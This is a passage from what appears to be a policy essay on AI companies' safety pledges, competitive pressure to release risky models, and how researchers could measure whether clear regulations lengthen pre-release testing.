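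Most real pledges lack such a penalty. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it might release a model with "critical" risks if a competitor had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. Like the pledge in the example, this one depends on what others do, but it doesn't penalize the company that moves first, and it leaves OpenAI free to follow. Companies that tried to punish one another for moving too fast would also risk the kind of antitrust case that their customers have already brought. The government could impose the penalties instead. If Washington made the White House accord enforceable against the companies that signed it, the accord would be close to the arrangement that the model supports.

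### Testing whether clear rules help

The simplest way to test whether a rule changes companies' behavior would be to compare them before and after it. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, which shows that rules affect what a company writes down. To find out whether they affect risk-taking, researchers would need to know how many weeks OpenAI tested each model before and after the rules, and how often it released a model despite an unresolved warning.

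Models also became more capable over the same period, which would have changed testing anyway. Smaller developers could serve as a comparison group, because California's law puts heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose the large developers lengthened their tests from six weeks to nine while the small ones went from five to seven. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the law would account for at most one of the three extra weeks. There are few such companies, so researchers would have to study individual releases, and the results would still be rough. Comparing countries would be harder, because laboratories often sell the same model everywhere and test it only once.

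All of these comparisons would mix up clarity with strictness, because a strict rule might lengthen testing even if it was badly written. To isolate the effect of clarity, researchers need a case in which the government explains a rule without changing it. The unpublished security framework could provide one. If the administration released it unaltered, the outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could record whether staff then tested for longer and reported more of the jailbreaks they found.
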